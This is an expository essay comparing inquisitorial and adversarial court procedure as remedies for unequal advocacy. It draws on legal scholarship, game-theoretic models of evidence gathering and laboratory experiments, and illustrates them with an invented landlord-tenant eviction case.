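# Inquisitorial and adversarial procedure as responses to unequal advocacy

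## How the two procedures divide the work, and where advocacy skill enters

Before a court can decide a dispute, someone must settle which facts matter, find the documents and witnesses, and ask the questions. Legal systems divide this work in two main ways. In adversarial procedure, the tradition of England, the United States and other common-law countries, the parties find and present the evidence, usually through lawyers, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, which most of continental Europe follows in some form, a judge or other official gathers the evidence and leads the questioning. The word "inquisitorial" comes from the *inquisitio* of medieval church courts, whose judges could summon and examine witnesses without waiting for an accuser. The word has unpleasant connotations in English, and some scholars prefer "nonadversary".

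The choice between inquisitorial and adversarial procedure matters most when the parties are badly matched. Advocacy is unequal when one party has more skill, resources or legal help than the other, regardless of the merits of their cases. A judge who hears only what the parties present may favour the better advocate over the better case. Having a neutral official gather the evidence instead seems an obvious remedy, but lawyers have argued for well over a century about whether it works.

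### Who does which job

In their pure forms the two procedures assign the main jobs as follows.

| Job | Adversarial procedure | Inquisitorial procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the issues | The parties; a fact that neither raises stays out | The court, within the limits of the charge or claim |
| Gathering evidence | Each party, for its own side | An official, for both sides |
| Questioning witnesses | The party that called the witness, then the opponent | The judge, with added questions from the parties |
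| Picking experts | Each party hires its own | The court appoints them |
| Deciding | A judge or jury new to the case | A judge or panel, often with the investigation's file at hand |

Mirjan Damaska, who taught law in Zagreb before moving to the United States and knew both kinds of trial, describes inquisitorial criminal trials in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). All witnesses belong to the court rather than to the prosecution or defence, and a lawyer who coached one beforehand would come close to committing a crime. The judge asks the witness to tell the story freely, interrupts only to clarify or to stop a ramble, and then asks questions. The lawyers may ask questions next, though by then only "a few informational crumbs" remain. The judge needs to know something about the case to question witnesses this way, and so works from a case file (dossier), the written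 record of the official investigation, which includes summaries of what the witnesses know.

In an adversarial courtroom, each side calls its own witnesses, often after hearing their testimony in the lawyer's office. The opponent then cross-examines these witnesses, usually with leading questions. The judge may intervene, but starts out knowing nothing about the case and risks reversal on appeal for doing so too much.

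Damaska thought the two procedures differ far more in who controls which facts the court must determine, and who collects the evidence, than in how witnesses are questioned, even though cross-examination is the more famous difference. This seems right, because a cross-examiner can only question a witness whom somebody has found, about a fact that somebody has raised.

### One dispute, heard twice

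In an invented case, a landlord sues to evict a tenant who owes three months' rent. The boiler failed in December, the tenant told the caretaker twice, and nobody repaired it. Local law allows tenants to withhold rent while a landlord knowingly leaves their home without heat, so on the true facts she should win. She is a self-represented litigant, meaning she has no lawyer, while the landlord's lawyer handles evictions every week.

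The lawyer's skill gives some advantage before anyone reaches the courtroom. The lawyer drafted the lease, which requires complaints in writing, and has kept copies of every demand for rent. The tenant complained to the caretaker in person. On the morning of the hearing, the lawyer finds her in the corridor and offers her two more weeks in the flat if she agrees to leave. A tenant who does not know that she has a defence may well accept, and then no judge hears the case under either procedure.

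Suppose the tenant refuses. In an adversarial court, the landlord's lawyer proves that the rent went unpaid. The boiler becomes an issue only if she raises it, and when the judge asks whether she paid, she truthfully answers no. If she does raise it, she has to show that the landlord knew. The caretaker's repair log would settle the point, but she would have to know that she can demand it. The caretaker testifies after an hour with the lawyer and now remembers a complaint about draughts. A good cross-examiner would ask him short questions about his rounds that week, but the tenant argues with him instead. The landlord's heating engineer dates the fault to February, and she has no engineer of her own to dispute this. After the lawyer's four-minute summary of the case, she uses her closing to talk about how cold it was.

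Real courts have tilted such hearings further, since a passive judge may be passive towards only one of the parties. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), quotes a study of the landlord-tenant court in Detroit. When a tenant had no lawyer, the judge ordinarily did not question the landlord about the claim or explain the possible defences, yet judges often asked tenants for receipts. Court staff helped landlords with their forms. If a landlord failed to appear, the court held the case open for about forty-five minutes while the tenant waited. Late tenants got no such grace period until the observers asked about the practice and the court changed it.

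In an inquisitorial court, a judge investigates the same case. The judge asks why the rent stopped in December, hears about the boiler, and orders the landlord to produce the log. The court appoints a single engineer. The caretaker gives his account unrehearsed to a judge who has read the log and can ask about a particular entry. At each point where the lack of a lawyer hurt the tenant's case, a neutral official now does the work.

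Skill can still matter, however. The judge has to notice that the date matters, and a nervous tenant has to answer clearly. If she truthfully adds that she lost her job that month, a busy judge may look no further. The landlord's lawyer can propose witnesses, suggest questions for the engineer and comment on the evidence at the close. And if the official who prepares the file misreads the log, the mistake goes into the record that the judge relies on, and nobody on the tenant's side is trained to spot it.

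### Four kinds of inequality

The tenant lacks money, legal knowledge, skill in questioning and persuasive speech, and a neutral judge makes up for these to different degrees. Money pays for the engineer and for hours of searching, and it lets a party wait while a case drags on. A court that investigates at public expense can replace much of that. Turning a broken boiler into a defence takes legal knowledge, which the judge has and can use for her if the rules allow. Her skill in questioning matters less once the judge asks the questions, although the result then depends on how well the judge asks them. The influence of persuasive speech is the hardest to remove. Even in the inquisitorial trial that Damaska describes, each side gives a one-sided account of the evidence after the witnesses have finished, and a party's own testimony can be clear or muddled under any procedure.

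People often group these together as "having a good lawyer", which makes it difficult to say what a reform has fixed. For example, providing a free engineer doesn't help a tenant who never mentions a problem with the heating.

### Accuracy, and the other things people want from a trial

Accuracy is how often the decision matches the true facts and the law that applies to them. Persuadability is how much a decision-maker's answer to the same case changes with the quality of the advocate. A judge who tossed a coin would have no persuadability but would be wrong half the time. A procedure can therefore reduce the influence of skill without improving accuracy, so the two effects need separate evidence.

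Damaska points out that a procedure which counters a judge's leaning towards guilt should produce fewer false convictions, but not necessarily fewer errors in total, since more guilty people may go free. He adds that researchers can seldom establish independently what happened in a real case, and so can seldom tell whether the court was right. This is one reason researchers use simulated trials.

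Fairness, as distinct from accuracy, concerns how a procedure treats the parties, including whether each had a real chance to put a case. *Accuracy in Adjudication* argues that a process for resolving disputes has to satisfy the disputants, including the losers, and the wider society, and that a society may for this reason prefer a procedure that is worse at finding facts. Cost also matters, because somebody has to pay the investigator. Party control is the freedom to run one's own case, which includes leaving things out. The tenant might not want the judge to learn that her cousin has been sleeping on the sofa in breach of the lease, but an investigator looking into the boiler may find out.

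### The classic arguments

The best-known defence of the adversarial method comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who worried about the human tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar" what one does not yet fully know. Damaska took the point seriously and explains how this happens. A judge who must lead the questioning has to read the file, and anyone who reads a file forms a tentative theory of the case. The theory shapes the judge's questions, and the judge then listens more readily to answers that fit it. A judge who doesn't run the inquiry can withhold judgment for longer while two advocates keep two theories under consideration. Psychologists later tested Fuller's claim experimentally.

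The argument raises a problem for both procedures in the tenant's case. An investigating judge who has seen many non-payers may assume she is another and ask about her bank balance. But Fuller's remedy needs two advocates who can each sustain a theory of the case, and the tenant cannot do that. When advocacy is very unequal, a passive judge hears a well-presented theory from the landlord and only some complaints about the cold from the tenant.

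The opposing argument is that trials reward tactics. Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked the "fight" theory of justice in his book *Courts on Trial*. A quarter of a century later, after nine years as a trial judge in New York, Marvin Frankel (1975) took up the complaint in *The Search for Truth*. He argued that the American system values truth too little. Courts wait for whatever the parties choose to present and almost never learn what they held back. He granted that advocates' techniques expose liars, but called them "equally lethal for heroes and villains". He doubted that more training in advocacy would help, since much of the skill lies in controlling how much of the truth comes out.

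Frankel did not, however, want American judges to take over the questioning. Without an investigative file, he wrote, the judge sees the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance", and may expose one side's secrets without ever suspecting the other's. He asked whether a judge with a file might do better, but did not answer the question. His own draft rule would have required lawyers, subject to privilege, to report relevant evidence they did not intend to use and to question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth. The landlord's lawyer would have had to disclose the repair log under this rule. Frankel said his views rested on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges. He also conceded that a simple preference for truth might conflict with deeper commitments to individual freedom and dignity.

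Marc Galanter's account is more about what happens outside the courtroom. He divides parties into "one-shotters", such as a divorcing spouse or a person accused of a crime, who seldom go to court, and "repeat players", such as insurers, prosecutors and finance companies, who go all the time. Repeat players write the standard contract, build up the record and know the clerks. They can risk losing a single case to get better results over many, and they can settle cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fight those likely to produce a good one. Passive courts add to these advantages by treating the parties as if they were equal in money, investigative opportunity and legal skill. Overloaded courts add to them too, because delay and cost push the weaker side to settle.

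A lawyer helps the one-shotter but does not close the gap. Galanter cites studies in which tenants and injured motorists with lawyers did better than those without, though the lawyers may have taken the stronger cases. He argues that even a specialist cannot give up ground in one client's case to gain it in another's, as an insurer can across its own cases, and is hired too late to change the terms of the lease.

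Being a repeat player also differs from being rich. In *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, Epp separates the claim that parties with more resources win from the explanation that they win because they play repeatedly. This distinction affects what a neutral investigator could do. A court-appointed engineer offsets the landlord's advantage in money, but nothing the judge does at the hearing offsets what the landlord learned about drafting this lease from a hundred earlier ones. Galanter called his essay speculative and warned against assuming that civil-law courts are in practice any more active than American ones.

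### Real systems are mixtures

Few courts match either column of the table. In *Evidentiary Barriers to Conviction and Two Models of Criminal Procedure*, Damaska (1973) traces the difference between the two styles of proof to three sources: whether the parties or the judge produce the evidence, whether a lay jury decides alone or laypeople sit with professional judges, and whether the judges already have a file from a supposedly neutral investigation. A country can change one of these and keep the others. In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), he replaced the single contrast with a typology based on two questions. The first is whether officials are ranked professionals whose superiors review their work or loosely organised equals, many of them laypeople. The second is whether the state holds trials to settle disputes between parties or to carry out its own policies. The answers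 combine freely, so career judges in a strict hierarchy may preside over a private debt case that the parties largely control.

Procedure also varies within a country. A German criminal or administrative court must look into the facts on its own initiative, while in most German civil cases the parties choose which facts to assert. Even in the United States, officials at many administrative hearings question the witnesses themselves. When Damaska wrote, France applied its strictest rules of proof to the gravest crimes and looser rules to lesser ones, and the accused could not choose between them. American defendants can choose, and most plead guilty, which replaces the adversarial trial with an informal inquiry by police and prosecutors. Comparing a jury trial with a trial in Paris therefore covers only a small share of the cases in each country. Damaska suggested that, across all cases, continental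 standards for proving guilt might be the more demanding.

More fact-gathering by officials does not guarantee better facts. Damaska guessed that inquisitorial courts receive somewhat more information in total than adversarial courts, but added that it may be less reliable. In *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, Lee (2025) contrasts his emphasis on judges' institutional and cognitive limits with Jeremy Bentham's confidence that admitting nearly all evidence serves the truth.

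Knowing that a court is "inquisitorial" is therefore little help in predicting how the tenant would fare there, because that depends on who raises the issue of the boiler, who obtains the log, and how well they do it. A neutral investigator might make the result depend less on anyone's skill, or might only make the tenant depend on the skill of the official who wrote the file.

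## Formal models of evidence gathered by parties and by judges

A neutral investigator helps a badly represented party if the investigator finds the truth more often than that party's own advocate could get it accepted. Some arithmetic makes this more precise. The formula below is an invented illustration, simpler than any of the economists' models that follow. A court gives weight *w* to the judge's own inquiry and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to a contest between the parties' advocates. The judge's inquiry favours the party who ought to win with probability *q*, and that party would win the contest of advocates with probability *s*. The rightful party then wins with probability

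*wq* + (1 − *w*)*s*

With a fairly good judge (*q* = 0.8), we can compare a rightful party who has a poor advocate (*s* = 0.3) with one who has an excellent advocate (*s* = 0.9).

| Weight on the judge's inquiry | Chance of winning with a poor advocate | Chance of winning with an excellent advocate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 85% | 30 points |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | none |

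The party with the poor advocate gains fifty points from a full inquiry. The party with the excellent advocate loses ten, because this judge's inquiry leads to more mistakes than relying on that advocate would. In general, more inquiry helps the rightful party when *q* is greater than *s* and harms that party when *q* is smaller.

The gap in the last column measures persuadability. It shrinks as the judge's weight grows, however good or bad the judge is. Accuracy, by contrast, depends on how many rightful parties have the poor advocate. With these numbers, leaving everything to the judge improves the average result only if more than one in six do. The share would easily be higher than that in a court full of self-represented tenants, but it might not be in a commercial court where both sides hire large firms.

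The formula treats *q* and *s* as fixed, which favors the investigator. A judge who depends on the parties for leads will do better work for a party who can supply them, so *q* may vary with skill. The parties may also change how much they spend on advocacy once it has less effect on the outcome.

### Litigation as a spending contest

Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, uses much the same weighting to study how much the parties spend. The judge's own findings, given a weight between zero and one, determine part of the award. The parties compete for the rest, and each gets a share proportional to its spending. When the judge's findings have no weight and the two sides are evenly matched, together they spend half the value of the case. Their spending falls proportionately as the judge's weight rises. Total spending increases with the number of rivals, and four claimants competing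 for one award would spend three quarters of it. Parisi compares this to advertising by competing firms, most of which cancels out.

Evenly matched parties each get half of the contested part, whatever the merits. If we change the model slightly so that a given amount of effective advocacy costs the tenant three times what it costs the landlord, both spend the same amount of money, but hers buys a third as much advocacy and she gets a quarter of the contested part. Parisi does not work through this case, but observes that a purely adversarial system depends much more on effective advocacy, and that the best advocates go to those who can pay. Giving less weight to the parties' efforts should therefore make the courts more accessible to poor people.

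Parisi also asks what weight would be best for society, given that the parties' efforts can inform the court as well as waste money. The best weight usually lies between the two pure systems. The judge should do more where courts gather evidence efficiently and where many claimants compete, and probably less in prominent cases, where the parties' extra efforts to inform the court are more valuable. These conclusions assume that the judge works as hard as the public interest requires. Parisi concedes that if the judge is self-serving or badly informed, there may be no weight that leads everyone to make the right amount of effort.

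A later version of the contest, which its designers also tested in a laboratory, works like an auction in which every bidder pays. A patient sues a doctor for damages δ. Each side chooses how much to spend and bears its own costs. The bigger spender wins, except that the side with the stronger case has a head start of θ, which is less than δ. To win, the patient must therefore outspend a careful doctor by at least θ, while a careless doctor must outspend the patient by at least θ. A larger θ represents a more inquisitorial court, in which the judge's own findings count for more.

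Neither side can settle on a fixed sum, because the opponent would either just beat it or give up and spend nothing, in which case the sum was too high. The model therefore has an equilibrium (a pair of plans that neither side can improve on alone) in which both choose at random:

- The side with the weaker case spends nothing with probability θ/δ. Otherwise it picks an amount between θ and δ, all equally likely.
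- The side with the stronger case also spends nothing with probability θ/δ. Otherwise it picks an amount between 0 and δ − θ, all equally likely.

Expected spending by the two sides adds up to δ − θ, so a bigger head start saves money. To find the rightful party's chance of winning, note that the opponent spends nothing with probability θ/δ, and the head start then decides the case. With probability (1 − θ/δ)² both sides spend, and each has an even chance, since the head start exactly makes up for the difference between their ranges. If only the opponent spends, the rightful party loses. The total is

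θ/δ + ½(1 − θ/δ)² = ½[1 + (θ/δ)²]

With damages of 100, a head start of 20 gives the rightful party a 52% chance of winning (0.2 + 0.32). A head start of 70 raises that to 74.5% (0.7 + 0.045) and cuts total spending from 80 to 30. The gain over even odds grows with the square of the head start, so a little inquiry by the judge achieves very little. Findings worth a fifth of the stakes improve the rightful party's chance by only two percentage points.

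These results depend heavily on the assumption that the judge, however little influence they have, always gives the head start to the right party. If the judge backs the right party only 80% of the time, and both parties can see whom the judge favours, then with a head start of 70 the rightful party's chance drops from 74.5% to 64.7%. If the judge were right less than half the time, a large head start would be worse than none. The model shows the value of a sound inquiry, but it gives no reason to think that judges' inquiries are sound. It also assumes that advocacy costs both sides the same, so it leaves out the inequality that worries critics of the adversarial method.

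### Judges who draw conclusions from silence

In a contest model, the judge adds up effort by a fixed rule, but real judges can reason about why a party has told them something or kept quiet. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake. They find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition to get all of this evidence.

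The landlord's repair log from the boiler dispute shows how this can work. Suppose the judge knows that the landlord has the log, which could show that he learned of the fault in December, January or February, or that he never learned of it. The later he learned, the better for him, and never is best. If he never knew, he will produce the log, so withholding it suggests that he did know at some point. If he learned in February, he therefore has a reason to produce it too, so that the judge does not suspect something worse. The same reasoning applies to January, so if he still withholds the log, the judge can infer that he learned in December. The judge learns the truth from one self-interested party, without the tenant needing a lawyer.

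For this to work, the judge has to know that the log exists, that the landlord has it, and what he would want to hide. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out all the information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for the judge's naivety or lack of information, because each side wants to disclose what the other would leave out. This is little help to a tenant who does not know about the log.

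Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares the two procedures when the arbitrator can't tell whether a silent party has no evidence or is hiding it. The parties can disclose or withhold any evidence they have but cannot misrepresent it. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the arbitrator ignores the parties and investigates alone. The arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, so the choice is between two biased sources and one unbiased source of similar quality. Shin proves that the adversarial procedure is always better, because it lets the arbitrator place the burden of proof on the right party.

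An example much simpler than Shin's model shows why the burden of proof matters so much. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are equally likely to be in the right, and the landlord can prove it 90% of the time when he is, but the tenant only 30% of the time when she is. An investigating judge whose ability is the average of theirs finds the answer in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, so he is right 80% of the time. A judge who hears the parties can reason that the landlord would probably have produced proof if he were in the right, and so rule for the tenant unless he does. A tenant in the right then always wins and a landlord in the right wins 90% of the time, so the judge is right in 95% of cases. The inequality between the parties helps the court here because a well-resourced party's failure to produce proof is strong evidence against him.

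The same example shows how the adversarial procedure can fail. If the law makes the tenant prove her case, as it did when she had to show that the landlord knew about the boiler, a rightful tenant wins only 30% of the time, while a rightful landlord always wins. The judge is then right in 65% of cases, compared with 80% for the investigator. Legal rules often put the burden on whoever raises a claim or defence, who may have much worse access to the evidence. Shin's result is therefore a stronger argument for moving the burden of proof than for leaving a weak party to prove her own case. It also assumes that the investigator knows no more than the parties do on average. An official who can order the landlord to hand over the log might know considerably more.

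### When parties can distort the evidence

Shin suspected that the result would not hold if parties could misrepresent their evidence. Vaccari (2021) confirms this in *Competition in Signaling*. In the model, two parties with opposed interests know the truth, which is represented as a number. The decision-maker should choose one side if the number is above zero and the other if it is below. Each party reports a number, and a party that lies loses more the further its report is from the truth. The loss could be time spent building a false story or damage to an advocate's reputation.

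Vaccari finds equilibria in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly, but they require the decision-maker to assume, implausibly, that a party who makes an unexpected report has deliberately harmed its own case. Under more sensible beliefs, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision-maker sometimes gets the case wrong. These errors occur in closer cases, because in very clear ones a lie big enough to change the result would hurt the party more than winning would help it.

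An investigator who usually obtains a precise signal of the truth can therefore do better than a judge who listens to these two parties. This result holds for any finite cost of lying, even though Vaccari favors the adversarial side in one respect by assuming that both parties are fully informed. It does not show that any actual court has a good enough investigator, and a clumsy one would still do worse than the judge.

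This model can represent unequal advocates as parties with different costs of lying. The decision-maker considers those costs when deciding how far to discount each report, so a judge who knew exactly how easily the landlord's lawyer could make a weak case look strong could allow for it. Judges seldom know this exactly, and a judge who underestimates the lawyer's skill will discount the landlord's report too little.

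In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) also let parties falsify evidence at a cost, but their court awards a sum of money instead of picking a winner. Plaintiff and defendant both know the correct sum. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating adds a cost proportional to the square of the exaggeration. The parties decide whether to testify under the adversarial procedure, while under the inquisitorial procedure the arbiter decides whether to hear one, both or neither of them.

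Suppose that cases of this type are worth 100 on average and testifying costs 10. Under the adversarial procedure, neither party testifies if the true value is between 90 and 110, because the gain would not cover the cost. The arbiter then awards 100, which is off by at most 10. If the true value is 150, the plaintiff testifies and exaggerates. The arbiter expects the exaggeration and correctly infers 150, so the defendant saves the expense of testifying. The two parties never both testify. The exaggeration wastes money without misleading the arbiter, but the plaintiff still has to exaggerate because the arbiter would discount an honest claim too.

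In an inquisitorial version of the case worth 150, the arbiter calls the witnesses. If only the plaintiff testifies, the arbiter might hear a claim of 160. If both parties must testify, each knows that its testimony will count for half as much, and so exaggerates half as much. The arbiter hears 155 from the plaintiff and 145 from the defendant, and awards the average, 150. Calling both parties halves the total cost of falsification, although it doubles the fixed cost of testifying.

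In this model, the better procedure depends on how much society values accuracy. If accuracy matters very little, the inquisitorial arbiter saves money by hearing nobody. If it matters a lot, the arbiter can insist on testimony even when the parties would have stayed silent. Between these extremes, the adversarial procedure usually does better, because the parties come forward only when the usual award would be very inaccurate. The inquisitorial procedure is better at every value of accuracy when exaggeration is a large part of the cost of testimony, testifying itself costs little, and cases vary widely, because calling both parties then limits the exaggeration.

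This inquisitorial arbiter does not investigate. Emons and Fluet justify this by noting that in civil cases the parties supply most of the evidence even in systems that lawyers call inquisitorial, and the judge mainly controls how they present it. Their arbiter also sees through every exaggeration, which leaves little room for a skilled advocate to win a bad case. Unequal costs would matter mainly when a party stays silent. If testifying cost the plaintiff more than the defendant, a rational arbiter would award a silent plaintiff somewhat more than the average, because the cost alone might have kept her silent.

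Lies mislead the court in Vaccari's model but not in this one. In *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), a revised version of the paper, Vaccari attributes the difference to the kind of decision the court makes. When a court awards a sum, a bigger claim can bring a bigger award, so cases of different value produce different claims and the judge can infer a case's value from the claims. When the court must answer yes or no, as in a criminal verdict or an eviction, a party only needs to make its case look just strong enough to win. Cases on both sides of the threshold then produce the same claims, and the judge cannot tell them apart.

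### Who searches, and who pays

In the models discussed so far, someone already has the evidence. But finding evidence takes work, and people need a reason to do it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that it can be cheaper to pay two people to argue for one cause each than to pay one neutral person to investigate both. They assume that pay can depend only on the final decision, since outsiders cannot easily judge how hard someone searched. Their model has two opposed causes and a middle outcome, which the decision-maker chooses when the evidence on both sides balances or when there is none.

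A simplified calculation shows the problem for the neutral investigator. A search for evidence on either side costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The investigator earns a bonus only if the decision favors one side. After one successful search, a second success would bring the decision back to the middle and cancel the bonus, so searching both sides instead of one raises the chance of a bonus by only *x*(1 − 2*x*). Searching gives an advocate who faces another advocate, and who earns a bonus only when her own side wins, a larger chance of *x*(1 − *x*). With *x* = 0.3, the expected bonuses needed to get both searches done are 3.5*K* for the neutral investigator and 2*K* in total for the two advocates. Once *x* reaches 0.5, no bonus will persuade the investigator to search both sides.

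The argument explains why a neutral official might stop after finding evidence that points one way. It is weaker where someone can check the work directly, as when senior judges review the files of junior ones, or where investigators care about getting the answer right. It also assumes that both sides have an advocate. If nobody argues for the tenant, nobody searches for the evidence in the tenant's favor.

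Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the judge's neutrality and find that neither procedure is always better. In their model, an adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court takes the average of a sample. Unequal resources would bias such an adversarial court. Suppose that engineers' estimates of a repair bill are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, and that the correct figure is 500. The tenant wants a high figure and the landlord a low one. If each consults nine engineers and shows the court only the best estimate for their own side, these will be about 900 and 100. The midpoint will average 500, and will be slightly more precise on average than the mean of all eighteen estimates. If the tenant can afford only one engineer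 and the landlord still consults nine, that engineer's estimate will average 500 and the midpoint will average 300. A judge who took a random sample would avoid this bias. A judge could also correct for it if they knew how many engineers each side had consulted, but lawyers do not usually disclose that number.

Deffains and Demougin (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure does. But the inquisitorial procedure may still be the better choice, because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, what people can afford limits the amount of investigation, which leads to the wrong level of justice, higher social costs and possibly large inequalities. If private wealth is the problem,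 paying for a poor defendant's investigator and lawyer might solve it without a change of procedure, and a state that will not pay for defence lawyers may not pay for thorough investigating judges either.

Many real courts combine the two methods, but adding an investigator to a contest between parties does not always improve the judge's information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when verifiable evidence is costly to disclose, each party may disclose less if it expects the decision-maker to learn more from elsewhere, and the decision-maker can end up worse off. When the parties must instead spend money to hide or falsify evidence, better outside information tends to make them reveal more. An active judge might therefore discourage a tenant from paying for an engineer, but also deter the landlord from hiding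 the log.

### The assumption behind each result

Each of these conclusions depends on an assumption that a particular court may or may not meet.

| Model | Conclusion | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Parisi | Parties spend less as the judge does more, and a mixed system is usually best | The judge works as hard as the public interest requires |
| Head-start contest | A more inquisitorial court is cheaper and more accurate | The judge's help always goes to the right side |
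| Milgrom and Roberts | One interested party may be enough to reveal the truth | The judge knows what evidence to expect, and nobody can fake it |
| Shin | Adversarial procedure always informs the arbitrator better | Nobody can fake evidence, and the investigator knows no more than the parties do on average |
| Vaccari | Inquisitorial procedure can inform better | Parties can distort the evidence, and the investigator is good enough |
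| Dewatripont and Tirole | Two advocates cost less than one neutral investigator | Pay depends only on the decision |
| Emons and Fluet | The better procedure depends on the value of accuracy and the cost of testimony | The arbiter sees through exaggeration |
| Kobayashi and Froeb | Neither procedure is always better | How much more the parties know than the judge |
| Deffains and Demougin | Adversarial procedure is cheaper for a given level of justice, but inquisitorial procedure may still be better | Whether private wealth limits investigation |

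## Laboratory experiments comparing the two procedures

The models give different results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how hard people search for evidence, how much of it they hide, and how well a judge allows for this. Experiments can test some of these assumptions. A researcher can give the same case to many groups of people and change only the procedure, which no real court can do.

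Nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts the same cases through both procedures with a strong advocate on one side and a weak one on the other, then swaps the advocates. This would be the ideal experiment on unequal advocacy because the change in the verdicts would measure persuadability. If the researchers also knew the right answers, the same trials would measure accuracy. Researchers have instead varied how many people present the evidence, whether those people take sides, who knows the decisive fact, and how much the judge's own findings count.

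### One presenter or two

The psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their graduate student Allan Lind began this line of work with *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), which tested Fuller's claim that hearing two advocates keeps a judge from deciding too soon. In Damaska's account of the experiment, college students decided whether a man who used force against an attacker in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard fifty short statements of fact, twenty-five of which favoured him. In the adversarial version, a student at a table marked "prosecution" announced the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" announced the helpful ones. In the inquisitorial version, one person announced all fifty, still sorted into two groups. The researchers had led half of the students deciding the case to expect that the man was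 guilty.

Among students who expected guilt, more voted to convict when one person presented all the facts. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the damaging facts. Among students who did not expect guilt, the number of presenters made no statistically significant difference.

Damaska accepted these results but denied that they compared the two procedures. In an inquisitorial trial the judge questions the witnesses, but these deciders only listened in both versions. They had no witnesses to assess and no reason to doubt any statement, so the presentations were more like closing arguments, which continental courts also hear from both sides. The evidence was also perfectly balanced, so a slight influence could change the decision. Damaska thought the difference might disappear if the deciders had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. There was also no correct verdict to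 check the decisions against, so the students who followed their bias may have been right.

Despite his objections, he accepted the narrower finding that, in a close case, hearing two people sum up the facts helps a decider who already leans towards guilt to resist that leaning. This is a good reason for an inquisitorial court to keep its two closing speeches, but it has little bearing on who should gather the evidence.

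Damaska also sketched a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunk driver killing someone, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and testify about it, perhaps with a false witness planted among them. In one version, a judge with a short file would question them. In the other, lawyers would prepare and cross-examine them in front of a silent judge. Each judge would then write down what had happened, and the researchers would check the findings against the film. He expected participants to be hard to find, since Americans seldom combine the jobs of examiner and judge, and continental lawyers have little practice in cross-examination. The experiment would also provide the missing test of unequal advocacy if one side were given a novice lawyer.

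### Partisan and neutral investigators

The North Carolina group next studied the people who collect the evidence. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a similar case. Two friends who gambled together had quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down and threw something at him, and the man on the floor stabbed his attacker with a piece of glass.

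The students worked in separate cubicles and bought facts about the case in five rounds. Each new fact cost more points than the last, just as a real investigation gets harder once the obvious leads run out. They then chose which facts to give the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning for their client. The rest were neutrals, whose pay did not depend on the result and whose job was to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student also learned whether the lawyer on the other side was a partisan or a neutral. The researchers controlled the supply of facts so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured that student's side.

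Partisans bought more facts than neutrals only when the facts were going against them, which gives limited support to the claim, common among defenders of the adversarial method, that partisans are the better investigators. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought about 26 on average and neutrals about 20. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ reliably. The judge also received no more facts in total from two partisans than from two neutrals.

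The mix of facts did change. Neutrals passed on facts in nearly the same proportions they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The table gives the approximate share of facts favouring one party, A, among those a pair of students sent to the judge.

| Share favouring A among the facts found | Two neutrals | A partisan for A and a neutral | Two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
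| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two partisans therefore made a lopsided case look more evenly balanced than the evidence they had found. When both students were partisans, the one with the weaker case bought an average of 27.5 facts and the one with the stronger case bought 17. If each passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would hear about 7 for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, a split of roughly 35 to 65. If both had bought the same number, the split would have stayed at 25 to 75. The student with the weaker case kept looking and the other stopped early, although the tendency to stop early was too weak to be statistically reliable when compared with the neutrals.

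Lind and colleagues saw this as protection for the underdog. An early search can turn up an unrepresentative set of facts, which two neutrals will faithfully report, whereas a worried partisan will keep searching. They also recognised that if the facts found so far do represent the whole case, two partisans make the stronger side's position look weaker than it is. The experiment cannot show which of these happens more often, because no judge decided the case and the researchers had fixed the proportions.

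The "underdog" in this experiment is also the party with less favourable evidence, who may not be the one with the worse lawyer. The tenant with the broken boiler has good evidence but nobody to present it. Equally able advocates on each side would, if anything, have made her case look weaker than it was.

The pairing of a partisan with a neutral comes closest to unequal advocacy. In that pairing, the partisan's side gained about ten percentage points regardless of the evidence. Lind and colleagues thought this might suit a country that wants to give criminal defendants a constant advantage, since in German criminal courts the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so. In an eviction court, the same arrangement would favour whichever party could afford a lawyer.

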